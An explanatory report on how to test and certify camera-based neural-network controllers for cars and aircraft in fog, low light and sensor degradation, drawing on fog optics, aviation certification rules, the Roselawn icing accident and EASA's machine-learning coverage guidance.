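# Testing camera-based learned controllers in fog, low light and sensor degradation

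## What has to be shown about a camera-based controller in fog, darkness or with a damaged sensor?

A camera-based learned controller uses a trained neural network to turn camera images into steering, braking or flight commands. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training program adjusts on example images until the function's outputs come close to known answers. Engineers use these networks in cars, drones and experimental aircraft because nobody has managed to write by hand a rule that picks out a pedestrian or a runway edge from raw pixels. But a network's behaviour depends on its training examples. Fog, darkness, glare and damaged sensors alter the pixels, sometimes far beyond anything in those examples, and the network still produces outputs. The US road safety regulator is investigating nine crashes in which Tesla's camera-based driving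 system was running in poor visibility, as the car news site Jalopnik reported in *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

Anyone who wants to use a camera-based controller on a road or runway has to show how often it will fail when fog, darkness or a damaged sensor degrades the image. This requires some knowledge of how these conditions affect images, and a clear idea of what kind of claim about failures would be sufficient.

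### From the lens to the command

*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) describes a vehicle camera as a chain of components. Light passes through the lens and then through the Bayer filter, a mosaic of red, green and blue filters that lets only one colour reach each light-sensitive cell of the sensor. Each cell builds up charge in proportion to the photons that reach it, and a converter turns the charge into a number. An image signal processor then fills in the missing colours from neighbouring cells, reduces noise, sharpens edges and corrects lens distortion. A fault at any of these stages reaches the network only as changed pixel values.

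Designs differ in how they turn a camera image into a control command. TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers a taxiing aircraft along a runway, uses a neural network only to estimate the aircraft's position and heading from the image of a wing-mounted camera. The network outputs the sideways distance p from the centreline, in metres, and the heading error θ, the angle between the aircraft's direction and the runway's. A conventional controller then calculates the steering angle φ from these two estimates. *SAVER* (2024), which presents a software toolbox for checking neural networks, gives the formula as φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ. An aircraft 5 m off the centreline and pointing 10 degrees away from it gets a correction of about 8 degrees. The formula has no way to detect an error in the estimates, so if a patch of glare shifts the estimate of p by 1 m, the steering angle shifts by 0.74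 degrees.

Other networks output the command itself. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) describes a network for the same taxiing task. Its last layer and the control law are both linear, so the designers merged them into a single network that maps a runway image of 8 by 16 pixels to a rudder command. The driving agent that Ceccarelli and Secci tested in a simulator falls between the two designs. Its network places five waypoints on the road ahead, and a low-level controller converts them into steering, throttle and braking. The term "learned controller" covers all of these designs.

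When a network estimates position and a separate controller steers, a tester can compare the estimates with the true position after a failure. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) collected simulated runs in which an aircraft using TaxiNet strayed from the centreline, then repeated them with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. The controller met its requirement every time, so the fault lay in the network. This test can't be done on a network that outputs rudder commands directly, because it produces no intermediate estimate to replace.

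### How the image degrades

Fog consists of water droplets that scatter light, and this has two effects on a photograph. Part of the light from an object never reaches the camera. Meanwhile the droplets along the line of sight scatter daylight into the lens, which adds a pale veil called airlight. As *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (2025) explains, the light from the object shrinks with distance while the airlight grows. The standard formula combines the two:

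I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

Here I is the observed brightness of a pixel, J its brightness in clear air, A the brightness of the fog, d the distance to the object in metres, and β the density of the fog. The factor t is the fraction of the object's light that gets through. It is nearly 1 close to the camera, where the picture looks normal, and approaches 0 with distance, so that every distant pixel approaches A. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, use this formula to add fog to clear photographs. They explain that fog looks grey because its droplets are large enough to scatter all visible colours about equally. They also measured the colour of fog in two collections of real photographs. In one, the average red, green and blue values differed by less than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, while in the other the fog was slightly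 blue.

The same formula gives the contrast between two points at the same distance, such as a tyre and the road beside it. Subtracting one pixel value from the other cancels the airlight and leaves the original difference multiplied by t. The visibility range, or meteorological optical range, is the distance at which t has fallen to 5 percent. Setting exp(−βd) to 0.05 gives a range of about 3/β. Meteorologists define fog as a visibility range below 1 km, which corresponds to a β of at least 0.003 per metre.

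The 5 percent contrast threshold is a convention based on human vision, and it doesn't establish how much contrast a neural network needs. *Measurement of Visibility*, from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), lists proposed values for the smallest contrast an observer can detect that run from 0.0077 to 0.06, "or even 0.2". Aviation settled on 0.05 because runway markings stand out less from the ground around them than a dark object does against the sky.

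The formula assumes that the fog is uniform and that A is the same everywhere, but *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) cautions that a constant A is generally valid only by day. At night, headlights and street lamps light the fog unevenly. The light that arrives from a lamp also follows a different law, falling off as exp(−βd)/d², so the distance at which a pilot or a camera can pick out a runway light depends on the strength of the lamp and on other lights nearby, as well as on the fog. Stretching the contrast of a foggy image back to normal also amplifies the sensor's random noise, by about fifteenfold where only 7 percent of the contrast survives. *SynFog* (2024) reports that in a real photograph, noise after contrast stretching rose with the density of the fog.

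Darkness increases noise relative to the signal because photons arrive at random. A sensor cell that collects N photons on average varies by about √N between exposures, which is 1 percent of the signal at 10,000 photons and 10 percent at 100. A longer exposure gathers more light but blurs moving objects, since a car at 30 m/s travels 0.6 m in a fiftieth of a second. Glare destroys detail in bright areas because a cell that is full of charge records the same maximum for any brighter light. Reflections between the glass elements of the lens also add flare, a line of coloured spots that can cover parts of the scene well away from the sun.

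Mud and water drops on the lens block the same part of the image in frame after frame and hide near and far objects alike, whereas fog hides distant objects first. *SoilingNet* (2019) describes a system that cleans car cameras by spraying warm water from a tank, which someone has to refill. Inside the camera, dead pixels leave black dots, and loss of focus spreads each point over its neighbours. Lost calibration is perhaps the worst fault because the image can look perfect. If a knock turns the camera by 1 degree, an object 50 m ahead appears almost 0.9 m to the side of where it is.

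How bad an image looks to a person is a poor guide to how well a network will perform on it. Ceccarelli and Secci applied 130 variants of camera faults to street photographs and tested six object detectors, which are networks that draw boxes around cars. They scored the detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 percent and drops with both missed cars and false alarms. Five hundred dead pixels lowered the worst-affected detector's score by only 4 points, from 88 to 84 percent. Every detector scored below 60 percent under a blur that left the cars easy for a person to see. The stronger of two versions of uncorrected colour fringing, combined with some blur, lowered one detector's score from 87 percent to under 1 percent. These detectors date from 2016 to 2020, and the ranking of faults by harm may well differ for newer ones, but testers would still have to measure it.

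### A car that has to stop in fog

The fog law matters for safety because a faster car must detect obstacles from farther away. A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) covers 15 m during its controller's 0.5 s reaction time. Braking at 6 m/s² then takes another 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 m, so the car needs 90 m to stop.

Suppose the visibility range is 100 m. That sounds sufficient, with 10 m to spare. But β is then about 0.03, and at 90 m the surviving contrast is exp(−2.7), about 7 percent. A detector that needs 20 percent will not pick out an obstacle until it is 54 m away. Solving 0.5v + v²/12 = 54 for the speed v gives about 22.6 m/s, so the car must not go faster than about 81 km/h. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset, comes in three fog densities, and the same calculation for each gives:

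| Visibility range | Distance at which 20 percent of contrast survives | Highest speed that allows a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 165 m | 89 m | 107 km/h |
| 100 m | 54 m | 81 km/h |
| 50 m | 27 m | 55 km/h |

The 20 percent threshold is illustrative. A detector that could work with 10 percent would reach 77 m in the middle case and permit about 99 km/h. Real detectors have no single threshold, because detection also depends on the object's size and background, but their performance can drop abruptly. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) added ten levels of artificial fog to footage of drones and ran a detector trained on clear images. In one example frame, the detector found the drone at the two lightest levels and missed it at all the others. Average precision, on a strict version of the measure,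 fell by 96 percent between clear air and the thickest fog, with much of the loss at the lighter levels. They made the fog thicker towards the centre of the picture by rule, without measured distances, so the levels can't be converted into metres. Still, a test report that lists only "fog" omits its density, which can greatly change the result.

### What a reliability claim has to state

The stopping calculation gives a maximum speed, but not how often a car that stays within that limit will hit something. A claim about that needs a failure rate, per hour or per landing, under named conditions and with a stated confidence. For example, the claim could be that a car driving on a motorway in daylight fog, with visibility of 100 to 200 m, a clean lens and a speed of no more than 80 km/h, fails to stop for a stationary vehicle less than once in a given number of hours, with 95 percent confidence.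 This confidence level means that if the true rate were worse than claimed, test results this good would occur at most 5 percent of the time.

*SAVER* comes close to this form. It tested whether TaxiNet, with random noise added to every pixel, would bring the aircraft to within 1 m of the centreline with a probability of at least 90 percent. The method required 381 samples, enough to estimate the distribution of outcomes to within 10 percentage points at 99.9 percent confidence, and TaxiNet did not meet the requirement. The test specifies the limit, the probability, the degradation and the confidence, but the result can't be related to operation at an airfield because nobody knows how often noise of that kind occurs during taxiing.

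Test results should be reported with their conditions, because the success rate depends on them. Fremont and colleagues found that TaxiNet met its requirement in 55.2 percent of more than 4,000 simulated runs, spread evenly over the hours from 6 am to 6 pm. The network did well in the late morning but failed consistently in the dim light of early morning, so a different mix of hours would have produced a different percentage. The choice of task matters as much. Given an entirely black image, Ceccarelli and Secci's driving agent still completed some runs on straight roads, because the car kept moving ahead and nothing was in its way.

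Degraded conditions can be common or rare. Night degrades the image every day, while a low sun reflecting off wet asphalt at the angle that washes out a lane marking may occur once in years of driving. Controllers can also fail when the image is clear. TaxiNet went wrong on cloudless afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow appeared in a bright, sharp picture. Developers can record common conditions by going out in them. Fog is harder to record because it comes unpredictably and keeps the cars and pedestrians that a test needs off the streets. For their experiments, Mohamed and Huang had 270,000 clear-weather training images to which they could add artificial fog, but only 1,140 images of real fog.

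An average failure rate can also hide a high failure rate in rare conditions. If fog fills 1 percent of driving hours and the failure rate in fog is 100 times the rate in clear weather, fog accounts for about half of all failures, yet the overall rate is only about twice the clear-weather rate. A developer could truthfully report that overall rate without informing drivers of the much higher risk in fog.

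### Two kinds of evidence

A system's operational design domain (ODD) states the conditions its designers intend it for, such as place, speed, weather and light. The term comes from road vehicles, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has adapted it for machine learning in aircraft. An envelope is a narrower region of operating conditions, bounded by limits on measurable quantities, such as a visibility range above 150 m and a speed below 80 km/h. Certified systems rest on an envelope argument, in which the system is considered safe because it worked throughout a stated envelope and something will keep it inside. The argument depends on measuring the right quantity in the right place. A typical visibility sensor, as the Met Office describes it in *How we measure visibility*, measures light scattered by air close to the instrument, so it can miss a fog bank farther down the runway.

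The other kind of evidence comes from testing under distribution shift, which is a difference between the inputs a model meets in use and those in its training set. Testers feed the model such inputs on purpose and measure how its performance changes. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) separates two types of shift. In covariate shift, familiar things look different because of weather, light or the sensor, as when there is fog over a runway. In semantic shift, the scene contains something new, such as a kind of vehicle absent from the training images.

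Training data may not cover every condition in the ODD. Dario and colleagues treat the data as lying inside the ODD, because developers generally collect it to represent conditions they have already specified. But an ODD might permit landings in light fog when the training set contains hardly any fog. An approach in light fog would then be an approved condition for which the network has had little training.

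## How do certified systems argue that their operating conditions are covered?

Aviation authorities approve an aircraft long before anyone has flown it in every kind of weather. They accept tests in a limited number of conditions, along with an argument that the results also hold for the rest. Manufacturers seldom write this envelope argument out in one place, but it needs four premises:

1. Engineers know which quantities affect the system's behaviour and can measure them.
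2. The limits set for those quantities contain nearly all real operation.
3. Engineers can infer how the system behaves between the tested points from how it behaved at those points.
4. Something keeps the system inside the limits, such as a rule in the flight manual or an alarm.

Suppose an autopilot has landed an aircraft safely in crosswinds of 5, 10 and 15 knots (a knot is 1.85 km/h). A claim about 12 knots depends on interpolation, the third premise. The lack of a test at 20 knots is acceptable if such crosswinds are very rare, or if the crew learns of them and lands elsewhere. If the landing also depends on the slope of the ground before the runway, which nobody recorded, the results of the three tests may not apply at another airport.

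### Automatic landing

In an automatic landing, the autopilot flies the aircraft onto the runway, usually by following the Instrument Landing System, a pair of radio beams that mark the runway's centreline and the descent path. In the last seconds, a radio altimeter measures height by timing echoes from the ground. Fog barely affects these signals, so airliners can land this way when the pilots see almost nothing.

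The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set nearly the same requirements for automatic landing systems. EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) lists the variables that a manufacturer must consider: flap settings, centre of gravity, landing weight, wind, radio beam characteristics and equipment tolerances. Visibility is not on the list because the autopilot doesn't rely on visual input. The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* adds approach speed, airport conditions and "any other parameter which may affect system performance", so the manufacturer must identify any relevant parameters that the list leaves out.

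For each unsafe outcome, EASA gives an acceptable probability per landing:

| Outcome | All variables as often as they occur in service | One variable held at its worst value |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown before a point 60 m past the start of the runway | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Touchdown more than 823 m past the start | 1 in 1,000,000 | not applicable |
| Touchdown more than 914 m past the start | not applicable | 1 in 100,000 |
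| Outer landing gear more than 21 m from the centreline of a 45 m wide runway | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Load on the structure beyond its limit | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Under the right-hand column, a system also has to pass with the aircraft's weight always at its worst value, so one that does well on average but misses when the aircraft is at its heaviest would fail. For wind, EASA adjusts the permitted figure according to how often airports report winds of that strength. EASA doesn't require systems to pass with two variables at their worst together.

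Manufacturers calculate these figures from simulated landings, because showing a rate of 1 in a million with 95 percent confidence by flying would take about three million landings without a miss. Engineers build a computer model of the aircraft, its autopilot and the radio beams. For each simulated landing, the program randomly draws values for weight, wind, beam error and other conditions, matching how often they occur in service, and records where the aircraft touches down. The engineers use the distribution of touchdown points over many runs to calculate the probability of landing outside the limits. Test pilots then fly a real aircraft, typically for about 100 landings, and the engineers check the model by comparing the recorded paths and touchdown points with the simulated ones.

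A rough calculation shows how much the estimated risk depends on the model. Suppose the outer wheels sit 5 m from the middle of the aircraft, so that the aircraft can land up to 16 m to the side of the centreline. If its sideways errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 m, it will exceed 16 m about once in 10 million landings. But suppose that in one landing in 1,000, a gust pattern missing from the model raises the standard deviation to 8 m. About 4.6 percent of those landings will exceed 16 m, so the overall rate is 1 in 22,000, more than forty times what EASA permits. A series of 100 test flights has a 90 percent chance of including none of these gust-affected landings.

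Both authorities therefore restrict how far a manufacturer can rely on simulation for conditions beyond those flown. The test flights should reach the full steady wind for which the manufacturer wants approval. If that wind does not occur during the test campaign, EASA will accept four landings in at least 80 percent of it (12 knots for a 15-knot crosswind limit), provided that the landings match the simulation and the autopilot still has some control to spare.

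Aircraft land faster in the thin air at high airports. A manufacturer may use simulation to claim airports higher than those where it has flown the system, but the allowed extension shrinks with altitude. Flights only at sea level support a claim up to 5,500 feet, flights at 5,000 feet support one up to 8,000 feet, and flights at 9,000 feet support one up to 10,000 feet. At 11,000 feet and above, simulation cannot extend the claim.

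The ground before the runway matters too, because the radio altimeter measures height above whatever lies directly below. EASA tells manufacturers to examine the effect of a sloping runway, a runway on a hilltop, and a 6 m sea wall just before the runway starts. These features were identified by examining airports where aircraft already landed automatically.

Errors in the guidance signal need a separate argument in the lowest visibility. The dangerous errors are large enough to put the aircraft off the runway but small enough that the monitoring equipment may miss them. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.115 Performance demonstration* (2022) accepts an analysis that covers every possible size of navigation error. For each size, the probability that the error escapes detection and puts the aircraft outside the landing limits must be below 1 in 100,000. The FAA has a similar requirement for satellite-based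 guidance, and doesn't let manufacturers improve the figure by arguing that the faults are rare.

The flight manual then lists the winds and runway conditions that the demonstration covered. Instruments at the airport measure the wind, air traffic controllers report it, and the crew can divert if it is too strong.

### Cameras that help a pilot see the runway

During landing, an enhanced flight vision system (EFVS) uses a sensor in the aircraft's nose, usually an infrared camera, that can detect runway lights and surfaces that fog hides from the eye. A transparent head-up display overlays the image on the pilot's view ahead. EASA updated its specifications for these systems and for automatic landing in 2022.

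The US operating rule, section 91.176 of the federal aviation regulations, requires the equipment to show the scene in real time, together with information such as speed, height and flight path. The picture must match the outside world in position and scale, and it must not obstruct the pilot's own view. If the pilot uses the picture all the way to the ground, the display must also indicate when to raise the nose for touchdown.

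The pilot is responsible for recognising the runway. Before descending below the height at which an ordinary approach requires a view of the runway, the pilot must find either the approach lights or both the start of the runway and its touchdown zone in the picture, and judge whether the picture reaches far enough ahead. One type of approval allows the pilot to rely on the picture only down to 100 feet, below which the runway must be visible to the naked eye. The other type allows the pilot to continue on the picture alone. In both cases, a pilot who loses sight of the required lights or markings must abandon the landing and climb away (a go-around).

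Authorities test the pilot and display together when certifying a related type of equipment, head-up displays that show steering symbols derived from the radio beams. The pilot lands by following these symbols. For a new system of this kind, the FAA typically expects at least 1,000 simulated landings and at least 100 real ones. The pilots should vary in experience, and they shouldn't know when a failure is coming. In some trials, the view outside disagrees with the instruments.

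EASA accepts a shorter test for these displays if wind is the factor that affects them most. Pilots fly 80 simulated approaches at the wind limit, and no more than 16 (20 percent) may end in a go-around, in which the pilot abandons the landing. EASA allows some go-arounds because abandoning a landing in time is a safe outcome. Its landing requirements also let manufacturers propose a model of fog for simulator tests of these displays, subject to EASA's acceptance.

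An EFVS manufacturer has to show that the display gives a pilot a usable picture. A trained pilot decides whether the picture contains a runway, so nobody has to show that software can recognise one in fog. If a learned controller used the same camera image to land the aircraft, the network would have to recognise the runway, and the display's approval would provide no evidence of how well it did so.

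### Ice from drops that were too large

The landing rules depend on good records of wind, but the measurements behind the icing rules had a gap that was closed only after a fatal crash and another twenty years.

Clouds can contain liquid water below 0 °C, which freezes when an aircraft flies into it. *Appendix C to Part 25*, part of the US rules for transport aircraft, defines an icing envelope by the amount of liquid water in the air, the diameter of the drops and the air temperature. The numbers go back to research by the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, NASA's forerunner. *Recommended Values of Meteorological Factors to Be Considered in the Design* (Jones and Lewis, 1949) suggested values for designing ice-prevention equipment, based on the available measurements and, where those were lacking, on theory. It became the basis for much of Appendix C, according to *NACA-TN-1855*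 (2023), a page on the specialist website icinganalysis.

Lewis and Bergrun (1952), in *A Probability Analysis of the Meteorological Factors Conducive to Aircraft Icing*, used data from flights over the United States to work out which combinations of water content, drop size and temperature an aircraft would be equally likely to exceed in a random encounter with ice. This is a careful way to define an envelope of operating conditions because it attaches a probability to the boundary. But the probability is only as reliable as the sample of encounters, and researchers at the time knew very little about large drops.

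On 31 October 1994, American Eagle Flight 4184, a twin-propeller ATR 72, was circling in freezing drizzle near Roselawn, Indiana, while it waited to land at Chicago. The aircraft had de-icing boots, rubber strips along the front edge of the wing that inflate to crack the ice off. According to FAA's *Avions de Transport Regional 72-212*, designers typically use the behaviour of drops 40 microns (0.04 mm) across to decide how far back this protection should reach. A drop five times as wide has 125 times the mass, so it follows the air around the wing less easily and strikes farther back.

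Ice formed behind the boots. When the boots inflated, they removed part of it and left a ridge that disturbed the airflow ahead of the ailerons, the hinged surfaces that roll the aircraft. The autopilot was flying the descent to 8,000 feet. As the angle between the wing and the oncoming air passed 5 degrees, the ailerons deflected by themselves, reaching more than 13 degrees within about half a second. The autopilot disconnected and the aircraft rolled to the right. It began to recover, but the ailerons deflected again when the angle next passed 5 degrees. All 68 people on board died.

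In its accident report, *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Loss of Control* (1996), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the accident to the ridge of ice, which came from drops whose size and water content exceeded the certification envelope. The NTSB also found the certification process inadequate because Appendix C left out freezing drizzle and freezing rain, which "can, and do, occur in nature". It argued that no aircraft should be approved for worse icing than its tests covered unless the manufacturer can show in some other way that the flight would be safe.

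French investigators, whose country had built and certified the ATR, instead blamed prolonged flight far outside the envelope, according to *Wx Watch*, an article from the US pilots' association AOPA. They also said that the pilots were inattentive, had used an unapproved flap setting, and could have asked to leave the area. Both sides agreed that the aircraft had left its envelope but disagreed about what followed from that. The accident doesn't undermine the envelope argument if the crew had the duty and the means to stay inside the envelope. But the FAA acknowledges that crews of such aircraft lacked the information to determine when icing exceeded the certified conditions, and that many believed an aircraft certified for icing could fly safely in any icing. The premise that something keeps the aircraft inside its limits had therefore also failed.

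The gap in the envelope was also partly known before the accident. Jones and Lewis had described freezing rain as one of four classes of icing in 1949. The NTSB had made recommendations on icing in 1981, and it later found that the accident might not have happened if the FAA had acted on them more positively. The ATR 42, a shorter version of the same aircraft, had also been involved in five incidents in severe icing between 1988 and early 1994. The FAA maintained that these incidents did not make the Roselawn accident foreseeable.

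Twenty years after the crash, FAA's *Airplane and Engine Certification Requirements in Supercooled Large Drop, Mixed Phase* (2014) added a second envelope, Appendix O, for the larger drops. The current version, eCFR's *Appendix O to Part 25*, covers freezing drizzle with maximum drop diameters of 100 to 500 microns at altitudes up to 22,000 feet, and freezing rain with larger drops up to 12,000 feet. A manufacturer can seek approval for all, some or none of these conditions. It must show that the aircraft flies safely in the approved conditions, and that the crew has a means of detecting the others and the aircraft can exit them safely.

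This last option accounts for the time an aircraft spends outside its limits. The manufacturer has to add up the ice already on the wings, the ice that forms before detection, and the ice that forms during two further minutes while the crew arranges a way out with air traffic control. Flight 4184 began its hold at 175 knots, a speed at which an aircraft covers almost 11 km in two minutes. With all this ice, the aircraft must still be able to fly through more icing cloud on its way out.

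Commenters on the draft rule questioned each part of the new envelope. One said Appendix O had too few flight measurements to have the same statistical standing as Appendix C. The FAA replied that the two sets of data were statistically similar. But it had excluded the University of Wyoming's measurements when it set the water content, because the research aircraft lacked the probes to tell water drops from ice particles. The standard cloud length of 17.4 nautical miles (32 km) was a practical choice, carried over from Appendix C because designers knew it.

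Manufacturers objected that they couldn't reproduce the conditions. Boeing warned that manufacturers would have to build new wind tunnels or search for very rare weather. The FAA conceded that few validated tools existed for freezing rain, but considered the available simulation methods sufficient when combined with engineering judgement. It made test flights in natural large-drop icing optional.

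The main new requirement also leaves out aircraft of 60,000 pounds (27 tonnes) or more, unless air pressure on their control surfaces can push back against the pilot's controls. No aircraft that heavy had suffered an accident or incident in such icing, and the FAA calculated that including them would cost more than it saved. Critics, including the NTSB, questioned the technical case for this limit, and some argued that wing and control-surface size matters more than weight. The FAA agreed that these features were important but kept the limit, and said it could impose special conditions on unusual designs.

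### From wind to pixels

For wind, all four premises are fairly well supported. Airports have measured wind for decades, so engineers know how often each wind speed occurs, and crews receive a current reading before they land. Interpolation is reasonable because the same equations of motion govern the aircraft at 10, 12 and 15 knots. Physical systems can change abruptly too, as the ailerons did at Roselawn, but aerodynamicists know that airflow can separate from a wing and can look for the angle at which it happens.

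No such equations govern a neural network's behavior, and nothing in its training ensures that it responds to similar scenes in similar ways. Interpolating by brightness from TaxiNet's failures in dim light, for example, would not have predicted its failures on cloudless afternoons.

Most neural networks are continuous functions, so a small enough change in the image produces only a small change in the output, but the change in the image may have to be tiny. Suppose a network estimates an aircraft's position in metres, and each of its five layers can at most triple the difference between two inputs. The whole network can then multiply a difference by up to 3⁵ = 243. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, a correct answer on one image guarantees an answer within 1 m on another only if the two images differ by no more than about 1/243, which is roughly one shade of grey in a single pixel. Even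 the lightest fog changes far more than that. The network may well behave much better than this guarantee, but testing it only in clear air and thick fog doesn't show that it does so in between. Coverage methods that divide the conditions into cells and test one image from each leave the same gap inside every cell.

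## Can the operating conditions of a learned camera system be listed and covered in the same way?

To get European approval for a machine-learning component in an aircraft, a developer will have to make much the same argument as the maker of an automatic landing system. EASA wants the developer to define an operational design domain (ODD) for the component and supply test data that cover it. Wind speed, weight and runway slope are already numbers, so an engineer can list them and see which values haven't been tested. A camera produces pixels, so someone has to decide which properties of a scene to list before anyone can check how well the tests cover them.

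### What EASA asks for

EASA's guidance applies to a machine-learning "constituent", which is a trained model together with the hardware and software that prepare its input and process its output. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) points out that the ODD describes the whole driving system in the car industry, whereas EASA's version covers only the constituent. A landing system could therefore work in fog by following radio beams even if the ODD of its neural network is limited to clear air.

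EASA set out its expectations in a concept paper, whose second issue dates from 2024. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, pick out four items that concern test data:

- DA-04: the developer writes down quality requirements for the training, validation and test data, including completeness and representativeness, and records where the data came from.
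- DM-07-2: the developer checks that the data follow the distribution specified for them, for example with a statistical test.
- DM-08: the developer confirms that the test data cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness".
- LM-16: the developer covers the ODD parameters in pairs.

Data are complete if they cover every relevant combination of conditions, and representative if they contain each condition in the right proportion. EASA doesn't say how to measure either property or how much is enough. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) also criticizes EASA for giving little guidance on an earlier step, turning assumptions about a whole system into evidence about the network inside it.

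None of this is binding yet. EASA published its first proposal for formal specifications, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act, and EASA wants it to be a general framework that other branches of aviation can adopt later. The trade news site Unmanned Airspace, in *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, reported a three-month comment period and a second proposal, planned for 2026, to carry the framework into the rules for each branch. The first proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) or works in a team with them (Level 2). A camera-based controller that landed an aircraft without a pilot's supervision would go beyond both levels. EASA has started to explore Level 3, which includes more autonomous systems, in a draft third issue of the concept paper.

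The industry's own standard is also late. SAE International, a US standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE have run a joint committee on AI in aircraft since 2019. Their standard for machine learning is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) records that the committee opened a draft for comment in August 2025. A presentation from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the publication target. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year US project, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

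### Dividing the conditions into cells

In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) propose a numerical measure of how completely tests cover an ODD. They describe a series of steps that lead from a written ODD to a list of missing tests.

The developer first groups similar parameters. For example, the type and intensity of precipitation might become a single parameter if a more detailed check finds no dangerous differences within the group. The developer then works out how the remaining parameters depend on each other. Some dependencies follow exactly from physics, while others, such as the effect of season on visibility, have to come from data.

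These dependencies become constraints that remove combinations from the list. The developer can delete a combination that is physically impossible, but needs the authority's agreement to leave out one that is only statistically unlikely. Leaving out unlikely combinations is risky for a camera system. For example, the developer could leave out dense fog at an airport that seldom has any, even though the network's training data probably contained very little of it.

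The developer next cuts each parameter into intervals, using narrower ones where small differences matter more for safety. Every combination of intervals is a cell. A program then compares the recorded tests with the cells and calculates:

coverage = (required cells that contain at least one test) / (all required cells)

The ODD counts as covered only when this fraction equals 1. Until then, the program lists the empty cells, and the developer adds tests for them and repeats the calculation.

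The definition is much stricter than earlier practice. In a joint study with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, EASA had divided an ODD by mission type and operating environment, and judged by eye whether the data covered the combinations.

Stefani and colleagues tried their method on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It has five inputs:

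| Input | Range | Intervals at first | Intervals after simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height difference between the aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice to the pilot | 9 options | 9 | 1 |

The first set of intervals gives 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 cells. Stefani and colleagues then reduced this to 192,000 by considering only encounters in which the other aircraft flies level and treating all previous advice as one option.

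Two constraints reduced the number further. The first excludes height differences too large to close in the time left. An aircraft changing height at 3,200 ft/min can close about 533 ft in 10 seconds. A near collision means a height difference below 100 ft, so two aircraft more than 633 ft apart in height can't have one within that time. With more than about 26 seconds left, a near collision is possible from any height difference in the range. The second constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically.

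The two constraints reduced the 192,000 cells to 76,416, a cut of roughly 60 percent. Stefani and colleagues had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations, which reached 6,455 of the original cells (3.36 percent) but only 2,001 of the required ones (2.62 percent). More than two thirds of the cells those simulations reached were unnecessary. Nobody had designed the simulations for coverage, so we can infer little about VerticalCAS from the low figure. The useful result is the list of 74,415 required cells that still need a test.

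The two simplifications removed 99.7 percent of the cells before the constraints were applied, but they are harder to defend than the height limit. The network still receives the previous advice as an input and could react wrongly to one of the nine options, yet a test with any one of them now covers the cell. Leaving out aircraft that are moving apart is also questionable. If the pilot's aircraft is below the other one and descending, a faulty network could tell the pilot to climb, and the required tests need not include that encounter. The height limit doesn't have this weakness because it assumes that the aircraft closes the gap as fast as it can.

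VerticalCAS also has no camera. Its cells are small blocks of the numbers that the network receives, so putting a sample in every cell would cover the whole input space at a known spacing. Pixels have too many possible combinations for this. One of the experimental taxiing networks takes images of only 8 by 16 pixels. If each of those 128 pixels had just two intervals, dark and bright, there would be 2¹²⁸ cells, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and nearly all of them would contain meaningless patterns. The developer of a camera system has to divide up the conditions that produce the images instead, so each cell contains many different images.

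### Covering pairs of values

The conditions alone can produce too many cells to cover. A runway camera might need ten parameters: fog density, rain, cloud, the sun's height, the sun's direction, water on the runway, dirt on the lens, distance, sideways position and roll angle. Dividing each into five intervals gives 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. At one second per image, a simulator would take 113 days to produce one image for each combination, and an eleventh parameter would extend this to a year and a half.

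Covering only pairs of values, as EASA anticipates in LM-16, takes far fewer tests. Ten parameters with five values each form 45 pairs of parameters, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, which makes 1,125 in all. Each test sets all ten parameters and so covers 45 of these combinations. At least 25 tests are necessary, and a well-chosen list of a few dozen is enough.

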